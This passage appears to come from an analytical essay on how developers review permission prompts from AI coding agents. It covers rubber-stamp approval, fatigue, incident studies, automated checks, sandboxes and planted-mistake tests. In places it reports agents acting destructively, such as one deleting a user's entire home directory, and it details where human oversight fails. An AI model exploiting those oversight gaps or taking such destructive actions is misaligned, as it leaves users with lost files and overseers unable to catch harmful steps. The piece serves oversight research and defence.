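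| Reviewer (invented numbers) | Dangerous prompts rejected | Safe prompts rejected | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 10 | 0 | 99% |
| Careful but fussy | 10 | 20 | 97% |
| Inattentive | 0 | 30 | 97% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The perfect reviewer approves more prompts than Claude Code's users do, and the two reviewers with a 97% rate could hardly be more different. Let *p* be the share of prompts that are dangerous, *c* the share of dangerous prompts that the reviewer rejects and *f* the share of safe ones. Then

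approval rate = 1 − *pc* − (1 − *p*)*f*

If 1% of requests are unsafe (*p* = 1%), catching all of them instead of none lowers the approval rate by only one percentage point. The rate depends almost entirely on how often people reject safe requests, which they might do because they want the agent to try something else.

Changes in the approval rate are just as hard to interpret. The rate was 93% in Anthropic's earlier post, so the share of prompts that people reject has since more than halved. People may have become less careful, or the agent may have made fewer bad requests. By June 2026, nearly half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, so the two figures may also cover different kinds of prompts.

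### Why people reject more plans

Claude Code can also present a plan for a whole task before starting it. People reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of permission prompts, and Anthropic suggests that people examine plans more closely. But if 39% of plans don't match what the developer wanted, a perfect reviewer would reject 39% of them. People may also reject a plan just to ask for a revision.

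If people do examine plans more closely, one reason could be that they see far fewer of them. Plans are also easier to judge, because a developer can compare a description in ordinary language with what they asked for. A command's effect may be hard to tell from its text. In one incident, an agent tried to delete a file named with a tilde, which also stands for the user's home directory, and deleted the whole directory. Mistakes in a plan also matter more, since a bad plan could waste an hour of work, while most single commands change very little.

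An experiment could separate these explanations by hiding the same mistake, such as deleting the wrong folder, in a plan or a single command. Some people would see it in plain language and others in code, after five or 50 earlier requests. If frequency is the cause, people should miss more mistakes after 50 requests, in both plans and commands. If plans are easier to judge, describing commands in plain language should close much of the gap between how many mistakes people catch in plans and in commands. If people still catch more mistakes in plans when the wording and the number of requests are the same, they probably pay more attention to plans because they expect them to matter more.

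### What developers say about hurry

Usage figures don't record whether someone was in a hurry, but developers can describe what they do under pressure. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of another 115. One interviewee said they often approved requests without much thought because they were "in a rush to deliver something or to finish something". Another described having three hours to deliver a piece of work, reading none of the agent's output and shipping it once it passed a test.

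Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they looked more closely at requests to change or delete things or to gain extra privileges. People may overestimate how often they would stop at a dangerous request after clicking through routine ones, since Anthropic's testers seldom did.

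Salerno and colleagues conclude that software shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a settled preference, because they may reflect fatigue or a deadline. A tool that learned from a hurried developer's approvals would keep applying the same low standard when the developer had more time.

Developers who review code carefully don't seem to be much more careful with permission prompts. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. This included 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to often approve actions without close review than those who hadn't (70% compared with 43%).

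The survey addresses workload only indirectly. Developers who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks were somewhat more likely to say they approved code they didn't fully understand (a correlation of 0.24). Being busy might lead people to approve such code, but approving it might also make an agent harder to monitor. Wu and colleagues leave it to others to test the hypothesis that people review requests less closely as the number in a session grows.

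### Approval in 290 incident reports

Surveys can't show how often careless approval leads to harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing access to files. The reports include both confirmed harm and weaknesses that had not been shown to cause harm. User approval played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let actions go ahead without prompts, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for a sensible decision (some reports fall into both groups).

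The researchers conclude that too many uninformative prompts drive people to allow everything. The reports don't show how much this adds to the risk, because nobody knows how many sessions went well. Of the 290 reports, 80 (28%) involved sessions without prompts, and Anthropic says that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts turned off. The two figures come from different products and periods, but if they were comparable, sessions without prompts would account for only a slightly larger share of problems than of use. People may also turn prompts off mainly for low-risk work, which would make the setting look safer than it is.

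The 31 uninformative prompts suggest a problem other than fatigue. Even a rested developer with plenty of time can't make a good decision about a command whose effect they can't work out, so showing fewer prompts wouldn't have helped in those cases.

### How experienced users supervise

People who stop approving each action may still be watching the agent. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions of experience approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which people interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%, where a turn is the work an agent does between one instruction and the next. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

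Part of the rise in interruptions could come from greater use of automatic approval, because someone who approves each step can reject a bad one without interrupting. But if both kinds of session have the same number of turns, this would explain the whole rise only if people interrupted about 21% of turns in automatically approved sessions and 1% in the others. That is a very large difference, so experienced users probably also became more willing to interrupt. However, users who reach 750 sessions may have been unusual from the start, since people who disliked the agent would have given up earlier.

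An interruption isn't always a sign of careful monitoring. People most often interrupted to give the agent missing information or correct it (32% of interruptions), while 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People also seem to make most corrections after the agent has finished a turn. In the sessions Baumann and colleagues collected, people interrupted 4.5% of turns but objected to the agent's work in 45.7%.

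If a user objects after the agent has acted, the agent can rewrite a bad function but can't restore a lost file that has no backup. Zhong and colleagues found permanent loss in 40% of the reports where they could tell whether the user recovered from the harm. Experienced users' style of supervision therefore works well for mistakes they can see and reverse, but gives little protection against a single destructive command.

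### Fewer requests and automated checks

One response is to ask people only about the few decisions that need their attention. An agent can work in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where it can't affect anything outside. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic found that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox cut the number of prompts by 84%.

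An automated check can reduce the number of permission requests further and make the remaining ones more worth a person's attention. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and the check blocks 89% of dangerous actions and 0.4% of safe ones. It would block about nine dangerous actions and four safe ones. If a person reviewed only those 13, about 70% of what they saw would be dangerous, compared with 1% if they reviewed all 1,000, so they would avoid the problem of frequent false alarms.

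With the check, about one of the ten dangerous actions would go ahead without anyone seeing it, compared with eight or nine if people reviewed everything as badly as Anthropic's testers did. But a careful reviewer who caught all ten would do better than the check. Anthropic warned in its earlier post that the check isn't a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems, and it still recommends that developers review major changes to live systems themselves.

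Evidence from real use also favours the check, though less clearly. Anthropic looked at sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the check. People chose which mode to use, and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

Zhong and colleagues propose holding back an agent's changes to files until the developer has reviewed them together at the end. The developer can then see what changed, instead of guessing from a command, and can undo it. In tests on 112 routine tasks, this approach needed less input from the user and the agent succeeded just as often. The system would still ask before letting the agent read sensitive files, because nobody can undo the disclosure of a password. A single large review could overwhelm people, though. More than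 half of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey found large or multi-file changes difficult to review.

### Protecting attention and skill

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that reducing the demands on people isn't enough, because long use of AI weakens the attention and skill that supervision depends on ("oversight degrades the overseer"). Like Bainbridge, they worry that someone who rarely does the work will be badly prepared to step in when the machine fails. Automated checks could make this worse, since people who see only a few difficult requests get less practice and know less about what the agent has been doing.

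Mitchell and colleagues want developers of agents to make people think at important moments, for example by having them record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. They want employers to schedule breaks, rotate staff between tasks, have them regularly work without AI and stop rewarding them for the volume of their work. They also support automated checks and reviewing related actions together, so their proposals are compatible with the first response.

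Their paper is a position paper, and nobody has tested the whole set of measures on people supervising agents. Evidence from other settings is mixed. Answering first helped with logic puzzles but not with heart sounds, while a short period of manual work improved engine monitoring. There is still little evidence that supervising agents erodes skill over months or years. The decline in Anthropic's experiment doesn't add to it, because testers wouldn't forget within one session what a dangerous command looks like.

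Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent acts, and that agents are improving too fast for people to keep up. The behaviour of experienced Claude Code users partly supports the objection. The second reply also applies to automated checks, which have to keep up with what new agents can do.

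Several of their measures would take time from people who are already busy. An extra question before each important approval might make a developer think or become one more thing to click through. Removing output targets adds no such work and is consistent with the earlier findings on accountability.

Employers could test whether any of this helps by planting harmless mistakes among an agent's requests and counting how many of them people catch. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends such tests, with software blocking the planted action before it takes effect. It also recommends recording how long people take to approve requests and how often they reject them. Twenty planted mistakes would be enough to distinguish a developer who catches 14% (about three) from one who catches 60% (about 12). Comparing busy and quiet days would take more, about 100 planted mistakes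 on each kind of day for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5%.

Planted mistakes also give people a reason to keep reading, because they make bad requests more frequent. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge staff. Developers who expected this might reject any unusual request to protect their scores. That would slow the agent down and make the scores a poor guide to how well developers judge real requests.
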